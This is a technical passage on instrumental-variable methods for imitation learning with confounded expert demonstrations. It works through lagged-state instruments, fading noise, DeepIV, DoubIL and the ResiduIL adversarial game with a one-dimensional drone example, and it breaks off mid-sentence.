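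An instrument taken from further back than necessary is still valid, so Shao and colleagues need only an upper bound on $k$, though a generous bound weakens the instrument. Their formal assumption is weaker than their argument needs, because it requires only that disturbances exactly $k$ steps apart be independent, while the instrument also contains all earlier disturbances. Suppose each shock affects one action and the one two steps later, so the disturbance is $u_t + u_{t-2}$. Neighbouring disturbances are independent, which satisfies the assumption with $k = 1$. But the previous state contains $u_{t-2}$ in full, and using it as an instrument in the original system gives a gain of −0.04, far worse than cloning's −0.35. The noise horizon has to be the number of steps after which *all* older disturbances are independent of the current one.

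### Noise that fades but never ends

A shock that lasts for exactly two or three steps and then vanishes is convenient for proofs, but a real gust is more likely to die down gradually. The simplest model of this keeps a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the disturbance at each step and adds a fresh shock:

$$v_t = \rho\,v_{t-1} + e_t.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the correlation between two disturbances is 0.3 one step apart, 0.09 at two steps and 0.027 at three. It never reaches zero, so no past state is a strictly valid instrument, and we have to ask how much bias remains.

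Return to the original dynamics, $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$ with $a_t = -0.5\,s_t + v_t$. These give $s_{t+1} = \phi s_t + v_t$, where $\phi = 0.5$ is the fraction of the distance that is left after the expert's correction. Let the disturbance have variance $\sigma^2$. Its covariance with the current state, $C$, and the variance of the state, $V$, are

$$C = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\phi\rho}, \qquad V = \frac{(1+\phi\rho)\,\sigma^2}{(1-\phi\rho)(1-\phi^2)}.$$

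If the instrument is the state $k$ steps back, its covariance with the current disturbance is $\rho^k C$, because a fraction $\rho$ of the old disturbance survives each step. Its covariance with the current state has two parts. One is $\phi^k V$, the old distance that the expert has not yet removed. The other comes from the old wind, which kept pushing the drone in the meantime. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives the bias:

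$$\text{bias}_k = \frac{\rho^k C}{\phi^k V + C\,\dfrac{\phi^k-\rho^k}{\phi-\rho}}.$$

Setting $k = 0$ makes the state its own instrument, which is equivalent to cloning. The table shows results for a short-lived and a long-lived disturbance, both with a true gain of −0.5.

| Instrument | Bias, $\rho=0.3$ | Gain, $\rho=0.3$ | Correlation with $s_t$, $\rho=0.3$ | Gain, $\rho=0.8$ | Correlation with $s_t$, $\rho=0.8$ |
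|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloning) | 0.196 | −0.30 | – | −0.07 | – |
| $s_{t-1}$ | 0.084 | −0.42 | 0.70 | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| $s_{t-2}$ | 0.043 | −0.46 | 0.41 | −0.16 | 0.81 |
| $s_{t-3}$ | 0.024 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.68 |
| Limit as $k$ grows | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

For $\rho = 0.3$ the method works approximately. Each further step back removes a little under half of the remaining bias, but it also roughly halves the correlation between the instrument and the state, which makes the estimate noisier. The best number of steps depends on the amount of data, and with a short record it may be better to accept some bias.

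For $\rho = 0.8$, going further back hardly helps. The gain approaches −0.2, however many demonstrations the imitator has. In general, if $\rho$ is greater than $\phi$, the bias tends to $\rho - \phi$, which is 0.3 here. The old position is a bad instrument despite the high correlations in the last column, because it predicts the new position so well partly due to the same wind still blowing.

The value −0.2 has a simple explanation. Eliminating the disturbance from the two equations leaves

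$$s_{t+1} = (\phi+\rho)\,s_t - \phi\rho\,s_{t-1} + e_t.$$

Exchanging $\phi$ and $\rho$ does not change this equation. An expert who leaves half of the distance at each step, in a wind that keeps 80 per cent of its strength, therefore produces exactly the same positions as an expert who leaves 80 per cent of the distance (a gain of −0.2) in a wind that keeps half. The recorded actions are also the same, because they are the differences between successive positions. A distant instrument returns the slower expert's policy, whichever expert produced the log, and no method could distinguish the two experts from this log alone.

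Shao and colleagues write that noise correlated at every time step is impossible to distinguish from what the expert intended. This holds in the example if nothing else is known. But someone who knows that the wind changes faster than the drone returns to its line can rule out one of the two experts, and the distant instrument then gives the right answer. Independent bumps to the position would also distinguish the two experts, because the expert's response to a fresh bump reveals the gain.

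So a past state works only if its influence on later states outlasts the disturbance. This requirement is awkward because a good expert makes that influence fade quickly. A sluggish pilot who removes a tenth of the distance at each step has $\phi = 0.9$, so the influence lasts longer than a wind with $\rho = 0.8$. With the better pilot in the example, it does not. Recording more often would not help, since the distance and the wind would both change less between readings, and the same one would still fade more slowly.

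In the extreme case, the wind stays constant for a whole flight and differs between flights. If it pushes the drone by 1 metre per step, the drone drifts until it hovers 2 metres off its line, where the intended correction of −1 cancels the wind and the recorded action is zero. A stronger wind leaves the drone further out, but the recorded action is still zero. Positions from many steps earlier still predict the drone's current position well, but using them as instruments gives an estimated gain that approaches zero.

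These results weaken one of the arguments for a finite noise horizon. Shao and colleagues justify the horizon by noting that the effect of noise such as wind often diminishes over time, but both disturbances in the table diminish, and the method fails for one of them. Shao and colleagues also argue that some noise is observed later, as when an airline eventually learns its past operating costs. If the imitator also learns those costs, it does not need an instrument. The price is the intended margin plus the cost, so the imitator can subtract the cost from the old price to get the margin.

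### What economists have found about lagged variables

Economists and political scientists have long used past values to try to avoid confounding, with mixed results. They often replace the suspect input with its own earlier value and run an ordinary regression, reasoning that today's outcome cannot have caused yesterday's input. Reed (2015), in *On the Practice of Lagging Variables to Avoid Simultaneity*, shows that this substitution does not remove the bias when the input and the outcome influence each other.

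Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017), in *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, reach a similar conclusion for unobserved confounders. They found 77 articles with lagged explanatory variables in leading political science journals from 2014. Of these, 54 gave confounding or reverse causation as the reason for the lag, or gave no reason. In their simulations, replacing a variable with its lagged value often led to worse conclusions than ignoring the confounding.

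Substituting the lagged value for the current one differs from using it as an instrument. In the two-shock example, regressing the action on the previous position gives −1.5/4, or −0.375. This correctly estimates how the action varies with the previous position, but it is not the expert's policy. The instrumental estimate divides −1.5 by 3, the covariance of the two positions, instead of by 4, which recovers the expert's coefficient of −0.5.

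Reed suggests that using lagged values as instruments is the better alternative, provided that they do not themselves belong in the equation. Bellemare and colleagues doubt that this will usually work. They show that a lagged input is a valid instrument only if there are "no dynamics among unobservables", meaning that the confounder at one time does not influence the confounder at the next. They add that nobody can test this directly, because the confounder is unobserved. Bellemare (2019) describes the practice as widespread in economics when announcing *Lagged Variables as Instruments*, a working paper with Yu Wang.

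Taken literally, their condition would rule out the 2022 model, in which neighbouring disturbances share a shock. But the two settings differ in when the confounder affects the input. In Bellemare and colleagues' diagram, it does so in the same period, as when wind moves the drone just before the reading, so the previous state is a valid instrument only if the noise lasts a single step. In the 2022 model, a shock takes one step to pass through the action into the state, so the noise can last one step longer. Beyond that, the economists' warning applies. A slow wind is a dynamic unobservable, and choosing an instrument from the past does not make that instrument independent of the wind.

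A lagged instrument may still reduce the bias. In the drone example with fading noise, using the previous state as the instrument gives a smaller bias than cloning for every $\phi$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1, but the reduction can be slight. For $\rho = 0.8$, the bias falls only from 0.43 to 0.37.

Economists who work with panel data, which follow many firms or people over several years, use lagged instruments more systematically. Their standard method comes from Arellano and Bond (1991). Suppose that a firm's employment this year depends on last year's employment, a fixed trait of the firm and a random error. Subtracting last year's equation from this year's removes the fixed trait. But last year's error is then part of both the change in last year's employment and the new error term. Employment two years ago predates that error and can serve as the instrument, as long as the original errors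 are not correlated over time.

Arellano and Bond proposed a test of this last condition. After the subtraction, the error terms of neighbouring years are always correlated because they share one original error, but error terms two years apart should not be. If they are, the instrument is too recent. An imitator could similarly check the leftover errors of a fitted policy for correlation. For the true policy in the two-shock model, the correlation is 0.5 between errors one step apart and zero between errors two or more steps apart. Passing such a test may not be enough to establish that an instrument is valid.

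Reed's condition that the lagged value must not belong in the equation itself also applies to imitation. The proof that $s_{t-1}$ satisfies exclusion assumes that the expert responds only to the current state, but human pilots react with a delay. Suppose the pilot's intended action is $-0.5\,s_t - 0.1\,s_{t-1}$, still with the two-shock disturbance. The ratio with $s_{t-1}$ as the instrument is then about −0.64. This estimate of the response to the current position wrongly includes the delayed response and overstates it, since the two coefficients sum to only −0.6.

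A related problem arises when the previous outcome influences the current one. An earlier value of the instrument can then be linked to the outcome through the previous outcome as well as through the input, which violates exclusion. *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022) addresses this by adding the previous outcome to the regression as a second input and estimating its coefficient from the instruments too. This input is called a *nuisance regressor* because its coefficient is of no interest in itself. Holding the previous outcome fixed instead would not solve the problem, because it would create a new statistical link between the instrument and whatever else influences that outcome.

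A linear regression with two coefficients to estimate needs at least two instruments. For the delayed pilot, the inputs are $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, and the instruments can be $s_{t-1}$ and $s_{t-2}$, since both are independent of the current disturbance. Solving the two resulting equations gives the correct coefficients, −0.5 and −0.1. The imitator has to keep the second coefficient here, because it is part of how the pilot flies rather than a nuisance.

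## How does imitation from re-simulated states work?

The ratio of covariances recovers a single number, which is enough if the expert's policy is linear. For any other policy, the imitator needs the whole distribution of the current state given the past state. One family of methods first estimates this distribution, then looks for a policy whose average output over it matches the average recorded action.

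### DeepIV

In *Deep IV*, Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2017) built such a method from two neural networks. Their running example is an airline that wants to know how ticket sales respond to price. A conference raises both demand and prices, but the airline doesn't know about it. The cost of fuel is the instrument, because it affects sales only by changing ticket prices.

For an instrument $Z$, an input $X$ and an output $Y$, the conditional moment restriction is equivalent to

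$$E[Y \mid Z = z] = \int h(x)\,dF(x \mid z),$$

where $F(x \mid z)$ is the distribution of the input at the instrument value $z$. The first network learns this distribution. If the input has only a few possible values, the network outputs a probability for each. If the input is continuous, it outputs the weights, means and variances of several Gaussian curves, which together approximate the distribution. The second network is the candidate $\hat h$, and its training minimizes

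$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \int \hat h(x)\,d\hat F(x \mid z_i)\Big)^2.$$

The integral is the candidate's average output over the prices that are plausible at that fuel cost. The second stage does not use the actual ticket price, which the conference influenced.

Older nonlinear methods wrote the unknown function as a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, then modeled the average of each one given the instrument. Hartford and colleagues note that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of functions, so it becomes unmanageable with more than a few inputs.

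Their method also allows a better check on held-out data. In the one-dimensional example, ordinary prediction error was lower for the clone than for the expert's true policy. With the previous state as the instrument, the second-stage loss ranks them correctly, at 1.44 for the true policy and 1.58 for the clone. But this ranking depends on the first network being accurate. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), an earlier version of the work by Hartford and his co-authors, also cautions that the check only compares candidates and does not show how far the best one is from the truth.

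### DoubIL, step by step

In imitation learning, DeepIV would have to learn the distribution of the whole current state given the previous one, and a robot's state may consist of dozens of numbers. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020) describes this kind of estimation as computationally demanding and often unreliable when the input has many dimensions.

Swamy and colleagues avoid most of this work in their DoubIL algorithm by using a simulator. The distribution of the current state has two factors,

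$$P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = \sum_a P(a \mid s_{t-1})\,\mathcal{T}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a),$$

and the second factor is physics, which a good simulator already contains. Only the distribution of actions has to be learned, and actions usually have fewer dimensions than states. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Clone a first policy $\pi_1$ from the recorded states and actions. It must give a distribution of actions for each state, not just the average action.
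2. For each recorded state $s_{t-1}$, draw an action from $\pi_1$ and let the simulator compute the next state, $\tilde s_t$.
3. Pair $\tilde s_t$ with the action $a_t$ that the expert's record shows at the next step, and fit a second policy $\pi_2$ to these pairs.

The name refers to the two rounds of imitation. In the example, at the moments when the drone was 4 metres to the right, the first policy draws actions with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the simulated next positions scatter around 3 metres. The recorded next action averages −1.5 over these moments. If the second policy matches such averages at every starting position, its gain is the correct value, −0.5. The recorded shock $u_{t-1}$ still disturbs $a_t$, but the simulated position contains a fresh random push instead of that shock.

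### Why a biased first policy is usable

The first policy is the right one to simulate in step 2, even though it is a poor copy of the expert, with half the correct gain. Step 2 has to reproduce where the drone actually went with the wind blowing. The first policy is a clone, so it learns the average recorded action at each position, which includes the average push of the wind there.

Using a better policy in the simulator would make the second fit worse. With the expert's intended policy, the simulated positions would average 0.5 times the previous position instead of 0.75 times. The recorded next action averages −0.375 times the previous position, so the second fit would give a gain of −0.375/0.5, or −0.75. Repeating the procedure with the second policy as the new first policy would therefore make the result worse, giving a gain of −0.75 in the second round and −1.5 in the third.

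Errors in the first stage do carry over to the second, and Swamy and colleagues bound their effect, which the original DeepIV work had not done. Let $\delta$ be the mean squared difference between a policy's average output over simulated next states and its average output over real ones, for whichever policy in the class makes this difference largest. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared difference between the average recorded action and the second policy's average output over simulated states. Then

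$$\text{PRMSE}(\pi_2) \le \sqrt{\delta} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

In the proof, the policy's projected error at each past state is the sum of two differences. The first is between the recorded actions and the policy's average action over simulated states, and the second is between the policy's average actions over simulated and real states. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of the projected error is at most the sum of the root mean squares of these two differences.

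Suppose the simulated positions average 0.70 times the previous position instead of 0.75, and the candidate gains lie between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of the position is 2, so $\sqrt\delta$ is $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. A perfect second fit makes $\varepsilon$ zero and returns a gain of about −0.54. That gain's projected error is about 0.05, which is within the bound.

Fitting the first policy too closely can easily make $\delta$ large. In a continuous system, states rarely repeat, so a large network can memorize the recorded action at every recorded state. The simulator then returns the recorded next state, including the shock, and step 3 becomes ordinary cloning with a gain of −0.25. *Dual Instrumental Variable Regression* (2019) describes a milder form of this problem as common to all two-stage methods, because with finite data the first-stage estimate biases the second stage. Splitting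 the sample reduces the bias. For DoubIL, this would mean training the first policy on half of the flights and simulating from the other half.

### Why one simulated state is not enough

In step 3, the printed algorithm fits an ordinary regression of actions on states, minimizing the squared loss $E[(a_t - \pi(\tilde s_t))^2]$ over the new pairs. In the one-dimensional example, this does not give −0.5.

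With one random draw for each past state, the simulated position has variance 4, of which 2.25 comes from the previous position and 1.75 from the randomness of the drawn action. Its covariance with the recorded action is $0.75 \times (-1.5) = -1.125$, so the fitted gain is $-1.125/4$, or about −0.28, which is barely better than cloning. Regression on the *mean* simulated position excludes the 1.75 of variance from the drawn action and gives a gain of $-1.125/2.25 = -0.5$.

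The recorded action responded to the drone's real position, not the simulated one, so the random part of the simulated position acts like the error of a bad position sensor and also shrinks the slope. Swamy and colleagues justify the ordinary regression by correctly noting that $\tilde s_t$ and $a_t$ share no noise, but it does not follow that $E[a_t \mid \tilde s_t]$ equals $E[a_t \mid do(s_t)]$, as they write. In the example, $E[a_t \mid \tilde s_t]$ is $-0.28\,\tilde s_t$, while $E[a_t \mid do(s_t)]$ has a gain of −0.5.

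For a general policy, the plain loss at a given past state splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(a_t - \pi(\tilde s_t))^2 \mid s_{t-1}\big] = E\big[(a_t - \bar\pi)^2 \mid s_{t-1}\big] + \text{Var}\big(\pi(\tilde s_t) \mid s_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the policy's average output over the simulated states. The first part is the loss that DeepIV is meant to minimize. The second part penalizes any policy that responds to differences between the simulated states, so the fit favors policies that respond too little.

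To minimize the first part alone, training has to follow its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the policy alters the loss fastest. The gradient is proportional to

$$-\,E\big[a_t - \pi(\tilde s_t) \mid s_{t-1}\big]\;E\big[\nabla\pi(\tilde s_t) \mid s_{t-1}\big],$$

a product of two averages. If the same draw stands in for both, the result is on average the mean of a product, which is not the product of the means. An unbiased estimate needs two independent draws, one for each factor. This is the *double-sample problem*, which Baird had described in reinforcement learning in 1995.

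In the linear example, two independent draws $\tilde s_t$ and $\tilde s_t'$ give

$$\frac{E[\tilde s_t'\,a_t]}{E[\tilde s_t'\,\tilde s_t]} = \frac{-1.125}{2.25} = -0.5.$$

This has the form of the instrumental ratio, with the second draw as the instrument for the first.

Reusing the same draws for both factors also works if more draws are taken, but the result improves slowly as draws are added. Averaging the policy's output over 4 draws gives a gain of −0.42, and averaging over 8 gives −0.46. Hartford and colleagues object in their 2016 version that this approach needs many draws for every data point. They recommend taking one pair of independent draws per data point and using any further computation for more data points.

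A year later, in the 2017 paper, Hartford and colleagues also tried the one-draw loss, which is an upper bound on the correct one. They say they have no guarantee for it and that it must do worse in the limit of unlimited data. In their simulations, however, it tended to give better results than the unbiased method under realistic limits on computation, because its gradients are less noisy.

The error from using one draw depends on how well the past state predicts the current one. In a linear system with an accurate first stage, the one-draw loss multiplies the true gain by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the current state that the past state explains. This share is 0.56 in the example. For a sluggish pilot who removes a tenth of the distance at each step, it is about 0.90, so the one-draw loss gives −0.09 instead of −0.1, while cloning gives −0.05. For a brisk pilot who removes 80 per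 cent, it is only 0.36, so the one-draw loss gives −0.29 instead of −0.8, which is worse than the clone's −0.4.

Someone who implements DoubIL from the printed algorithm would get this bias without any sign that something was wrong. The experiments used a different version, which Swamy and colleagues describe in their appendix. Its loss estimates the error twice, from independent sets of simulated states, and multiplies the two estimates. They block the gradient through one estimate so that the resulting gradient is correct. Each estimate averages over 4 simulated states, or 8 for Ant, a four-legged walking robot.

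The error bound also needs the corrected loss to be useful. Under the plain loss, the best policy in the example still has a mean squared error of about 1.68, which would make $\sqrt\varepsilon$ about 1.3. The bound still holds, since the actual projected error is 0.33, but it is very loose.

### Why the average state is not enough either

Averaging the simulated states before the regression avoids the double-sample problem and gives the right gain in the example, but it relies on the policy being linear. Swamy informally describes the method as fitting a model of the state and a model of the action, both given the past state, and then regressing one on the other. If these models predict only averages, this procedure is two-stage least squares and also relies on a linear policy.

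Suppose a pilot ignores any drift of up to 2 metres and corrects only the excess. If the drone is equally likely to end up 1 metre or 3 metres to the right, the pilot's average action is −0.5, even though the pilot would do nothing at the average position of 2 metres.

Nonlinear dynamics cause a similar error one step earlier. Suppose the drone hovers against a wall on its right and its action is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The wall blocks the +1 action, and the −1 action moves the drone a metre away, so its average distance from the wall is half a metre. If the simulator received only the average action, zero, it would leave the drone at the wall. So the method must draw actions at random before simulating, and apply the policy to each simulated state before averaging.

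The first policy must also reproduce the spread of the actions correctly. Suppose that, for the tolerant pilot, the first stage predicts the correct average of 2 metres but puts the drone at 0 or 4 metres instead of 1 or 3. The average excess over 2 metres is then 1 metre instead of half a metre, and the pilot seems to remove only half of the excess. Swamy and colleagues fitted only the mean of the first policy and added Gaussian noise of a suitable size. This was reasonable in their experiments because the noise they had added to the expert was also Gaussian. They say that more complex noise would need a more elaborate first stage.

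Another approach is to predict the average of each feature the policy uses. If the policy is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $\pi(s) = \sum_j w_j \phi_j(s)$, then its average output is the same weighted sum of the average features. For the tolerant pilot, the feature is the excess over 2 metres, which averages 0.5 metres. Dividing the average action of −0.5 by this average gives the correct response of −1 per metre of excess. The second stage uses no random draws, so the double-sample problem doesn't arise.

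*Kernel Instrumental Variable Regression* (2019) does this with a very rich set of features, for which the first stage can be solved exactly. It reports lower variance than sampling from a learned distribution. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* learns the features with neural networks instead. Both are general instrumental variable methods, not imitation algorithms.

### Simulating several steps at once

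When the noise lasts longer, the nearest valid instrument is several steps back. Zeng and colleagues extend DoubIL to this case in the simulator version of C2L. After a test selects a past state $s_k$ as the instrument, they start the simulator at $s_k$ and let the cloned policy act at every step until time $t$. They then fit the final policy to the simulated states and the recorded actions $a_t$, using the same plain squared loss as the printed DoubIL algorithm.

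The longer simulation introduces a new error because it relies on the recorded states being *Markov*, which means that once the current state is known, nothing earlier helps to predict the next one. Persistent noise breaks this assumption. For example, two drones at the same position may have arrived there in different winds, and their earlier positions give some information about which wind is still blowing.

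A calculation in the one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. Use $s_{t-2}$ as the instrument, which is valid though further back than necessary, and follow the drone from 4 metres:

| | Recorded average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| Position at $t-2$ | 4 | 4 |
| Position at $t-1$ | 3 | 3 |
| Position at $t$ | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The first simulated step is right, as in DoubIL. At the second step, the clone moves a drone at 3 metres by −0.75 on average, because wind is pushing most drones at that position against the expert's correction. But among drones that were at 4 metres at $t-2$, the shocks still active at $t-1$ average to zero, so the average movement is the expert's correction alone, −1.5. The true slope of $s_t$ on $s_{t-2}$ is therefore 0.375, while composing two one-step predictions gives $0.75^2 = 0.5625$.

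The recorded action at time $t$ averages −0.75 for these drones. Dividing by the correct position of 1.5 gives a gain of −0.5, but dividing by the simulated position of 2.25 gives −0.33. This error remains even with unlimited data, a perfect simulator and two independent sets of draws. With the plain squared loss, the gain is about −0.11, which is worse than cloning.

In this system C2L should select $s_{t-1}$, which leaves only one step to simulate. The error matters when the noise lasts longer. With three shocks in each disturbance, the nearest valid instrument is $s_{t-2}$, and the composed simulation gives −0.39 with independent draws or −0.20 with the plain loss. Both improve on cloning, which gives −0.16, but neither converges to −0.5.

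Zeng and colleagues correctly argue that the simulated states are unconfounded because they are independent of the recorded shocks given the instrument. The second stage also requires the simulated states to have the same distribution as the real states, given the same instrument.

One remedy is to learn the distribution of $s_t$ given $s_k$ directly from the recordings, which gives up most of the benefit of the simulator. The other is to let the cloned policy use everything that has happened in the simulation since $s_k$. In the two-shock example, the second simulated action then also depends on the first. The clone from the first section that took the previous action as an input has the right form, $-0.36\,s_{t-1} + 0.43\,a_{t-2}$. At an average position of 3 metres and an average previous action of −1, it moves the drone by −1.5, and the estimated gain is −0.5 again. That clone flew worse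 than the simpler one because it tended to repeat its own actions, but this tendency also makes it a better model of how the wind carried the expert.

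## How does imitation as a two-player game work?

DoubIL needs a simulator or a learned distribution of the current state given the past one. ResiduIL, the second algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, needs only the recorded triples $(s_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$. It trains two functions against each other, the policy and an adversary that predicts the policy's errors from the past state.

### From the moment restriction to a payoff

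Write the policy's average error at a past state $z$ as

$$r_\pi(z) = E[a_t - \pi(s_t) \mid s_{t-1} = z].$$

The conditional moment restriction requires $r_\pi(z) = 0$ at every $z$. Since finite data rule out an exact solution, Swamy and colleagues allow each past state some slack $\delta_z \ge 0$ and keep the slack small:

$$\min_{\pi,\,\delta}\ \tfrac12 E[\delta_z^2] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |r_\pi(z)| \le \delta_z \ \text{ for every } z.$$

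The standard way to handle such constraints is to give each one a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda_z$, a price for violating it, and add the priced violations to the objective. If each past state counts by its probability $P(z)$, the result is the Lagrangian

$$\sum_z P(z)\left[\lambda_z\big(r_\pi(z) - \delta_z\big) + \tfrac12\delta_z^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta_z$ to zero gives $\delta_z = \lambda_z$, and substituting this leaves $\sum_z P(z)\,[\lambda_z r_\pi(z) - \tfrac12\lambda_z^2]$. (Strictly, the absolute value stands for two constraints, one for errors in each direction, with a nonnegative multiplier each. At most one of them matters at any $z$, so a single multiplier that may be negative does the same work.)

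Now let a function $f$ supply the multipliers, so that $f(z) = \lambda_z$, and double everything. Because $f$ depends only on the past state, averaging $r_\pi(s_{t-1})f(s_{t-1})$ is the same as averaging the raw errors multiplied by $f(s_{t-1})$. The payoff is therefore

$$E\big[2\,(a_t - \pi(s_t))\,f(s_{t-1}) - f(s_{t-1})^2\big],$$

which the policy minimizes and the adversary $f$ maximizes. Every term is an average over recorded steps, so nobody has to estimate a conditional distribution first.

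### What the two players do

Completing the square shows what the best adversary is. At each past state, $2 r_\pi f - f^2 = r_\pi^2 - (f - r_\pi)^2$, so the payoff equals

$$E[r_\pi(s_{t-1})^2] - E\big[(f(s_{t-1}) - r_\pi(s_{t-1}))^2\big].$$

The first term is the squared projected error, and the second is the adversary's mistake in predicting the projected error. The adversary's best choice is $f = r_\pi$, which makes the payoff equal to the squared projected error, the quantity the policy should minimize.

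When the drone was 4 metres to the right one step earlier, the recorded actions average −1.5 and the outputs of the clone with a gain of −0.25 average −0.75. The best adversary returns the difference, which is also −0.75. Changing the policy until the adversary has no difference left to predict removes this error. The past state carries no information about the wind in the current action, so the policy gains nothing by fitting that wind.

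This method differs from cloning only in the adversary's input. If $f$ took the current state $s_t$ as its input, the same algebra would give the squared distance between the policy and the average recorded action at each state, which cloning minimizes.

The game also avoids the double-sample problem. The policy's gradient is $-2E[f(s_{t-1})\,\nabla\pi(s_t)]$. DoubIL estimates two averages from separate draws, but here the adversary $f$ has already learned one of them, so one recorded state per step is enough.

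### The example with linear players

In the one-dimensional example, let the policy be $\pi(s) = \theta s$ and the adversary $f(s) = ws$. With the variance of 4 and the covariances of 3 and −1.5 from the earlier ratio, the payoff is

$$2w(-1.5 - 3\theta) - 4w^2.$$

It is largest at $w = -(1.5 + 3\theta)/4$, where it equals

$$\frac{(1.5 + 3\theta)^2}{4}.$$

This is zero only at $\theta = -0.5$, the expert's gain. For the clone it is about 0.14, which corresponds to a projected error of 0.375. Restricting the adversary to linear functions does not weaken it if the shocks are Gaussian, because the average error is then a linear function of the past state.

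### The econometric ancestors

The game is older than its use in imitation. In the *generalized method of moments* (GMM), which Hansen introduced in 1982, an economist picks some functions $f_1, \dots, f_m$ of the instrument and looks for a model whose errors average to zero when multiplied by each function. The conditional restriction implies infinitely many such conditions, and it is hard to know which to impose. *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments* (2018) had an adversary search for violated conditions during estimation, and compared the adversary's feedback to that in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to detect another's fakes.

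In *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020) developed this into the method now known as AGMM and added the penalty on $f^2$. ResiduIL uses their game with the previous state as the instrument. The offline version of C2L, by Zeng and colleagues, uses the same game, but its instrument is an earlier state that has passed a test.

*Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis* (Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel, 2019) introduces DeepGMM, which uses neural networks for both players and a different penalty, $f^2$ multiplied by the squared error of an earlier estimate of the model. The best adversary's payoff is then $r_\pi(z)^2$ divided by the error variance at $z$, so a violation counts for less where the data are noisy. This would help with a drone that flies through both sheltered and gusty places. In the one-dimensional example,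 the variance is the same everywhere, so the two penalties lead to the same policy.

### How large the adversary's class must be

Dikkala and colleagues show that the adversary's class should contain every function of the form $E[h(X) - h'(X) \mid Z]$, where $h$ and $h'$ are two candidate models. In imitation, each of these functions is the average difference between two policies, given the past state. For linear policies in the example, each function is a straight line whose slope is 0.75 times the difference between the two policies' gains.

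If a class lacks these functions, a wrong policy can achieve a payoff of zero. Suppose the adversary's functions depend only on how far the drone was from its line one step earlier, and not on which side it was. Errors to the left and right then cancel in every average, so *any* gain achieves a payoff of zero.

A class that is too large fails in another way. An unrestricted adversary can memorize the error at every recorded past state, much as DoubIL's first policy could memorize the actions. Its best payoff on the recorded data is then the plain mean squared error, and the policy that minimizes this error is the clone. Bennett and colleagues prove the same equivalence for GMM with all square-integrable functions of a continuous instrument.

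Between these extremes, the bias changes gradually. An adversary that is a weighted sum of $K$ functions, fitted to $n$ steps, explains roughly a fraction $K/n$ of the unpredictable errors by chance. If the steps were independent, one weight for every ten steps would move the gain in the example to about −0.46, and one for every two would move it to about −0.34. The error bound of Dikkala and colleagues accounts for both dangers, with one term that grows with the distance between the adversary's class and the functions it should contain, and another that grows with the complexity of the classes relative to the amount of data.

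### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

Training stops before either player has fully optimized its choice. Swamy and colleagues call a policy $\hat\pi$ and an adversary $\hat f$ an *ε-approximate equilibrium* if changing $f$ alone could raise the payoff by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and changing $\pi$ alone could lower it by at most $\varepsilon/2$. They prove that $\hat\pi$ then has a projected error of at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

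The proof bounds the current payoff from below and above. The best adversary against $\hat\pi$ would reach a payoff equal to the squared projected error, so the current payoff is at least that error minus $\varepsilon/2$. The expert's true policy, played against $\hat f$, would have errors that average to zero, leaving a payoff of $-E[\hat f^2]$, which is at most zero. The current payoff is therefore at most $\varepsilon/2$. Together, these bounds imply that the squared projected error is at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gain must lie between about −0.57 and −0.43.

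The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy and that the adversary's class contains the average error of every candidate policy. Both classes must also be bounded, closed under negation, convex and compact. A class is convex if a weighted average of any two members is also a member, which is generally not true of neural networks of a fixed size. The payoff is well behaved as a function of the two players' outputs but, as Bennett and colleagues note, may not be as a function of the network weights that training adjusts. The theorem describes how good an equilibrium is, but it doesn't guarantee that training neural networks will find one.

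### Why ordinary training can circle

If each player follows its own gradient, the two can circle the solution instead of converging to it. In the example, the payoff is $-6we - 4w^2$, where $e = \theta + 0.5$ is the error in the gain. If the penalty term $4w^2$ is removed and both players take simultaneous steps of size 0.05, their distance from the solution grows by about 4 per cent at every step.

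ResiduIL uses *optimistic mirror descent*, which corrects each gradient by its latest change:

$$\pi \leftarrow \pi - \eta\,(2g_\pi - \tilde g_\pi), \qquad f \leftarrow f + \eta\,(2g_f - \tilde g_f).$$

$g$ is the current gradient, $\tilde g$ is the previous one and $\eta$ is the step size. The correction adjusts for where the opponent is heading. With the same step size and still no penalty, the distance eventually shrinks by about 5 per cent per step.

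The penalty also damps the updates. With $4w^2$ restored, even the plain updates get about 17 per cent closer to the solution at each step. Bennett and colleagues found their penalty "crucial for solving the game". They also found an optimistic version of the Adam optimizer more stable than ordinary Adam or stochastic gradient descent.

Swamy and colleagues likewise ran optimistic Adam rather than the printed update. Their settings list an "f norm penalty" of 0.001, which they don't define, while the printed payoff gives $f^2$ a weight of 1. If 0.001 was the weight they used on $f^2$, the ideal game would have the same solution but hardly any damping, so the plain updates in the example would diverge again and convergence would depend on the optimistic correction.

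Deciding when to stop training is also hard, because the payoff depends on the current adversary, and a low payoff may only mean that the adversary is weak. Bennett and colleagues keep every adversary that appeared during training, across all settings tried. They score each candidate on held-out data by the largest violation that any of these adversaries gives, then select the candidate with the lowest score.

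### The cloning penalty

In the lunar lander experiments, ResiduIL's settings also include a behavioral cloning regularizer with a weight of 0.05. Swamy and colleagues do not explain the choice or write out the modified loss. The regularizer is likely there for stability, since the cloning error gives the policy a target that doesn't change as the adversary does.

The price is a bias that more data will not remove. If the penalty adds 0.05 times the mean squared cloning error to the payoff as printed, the policy in the example minimizes

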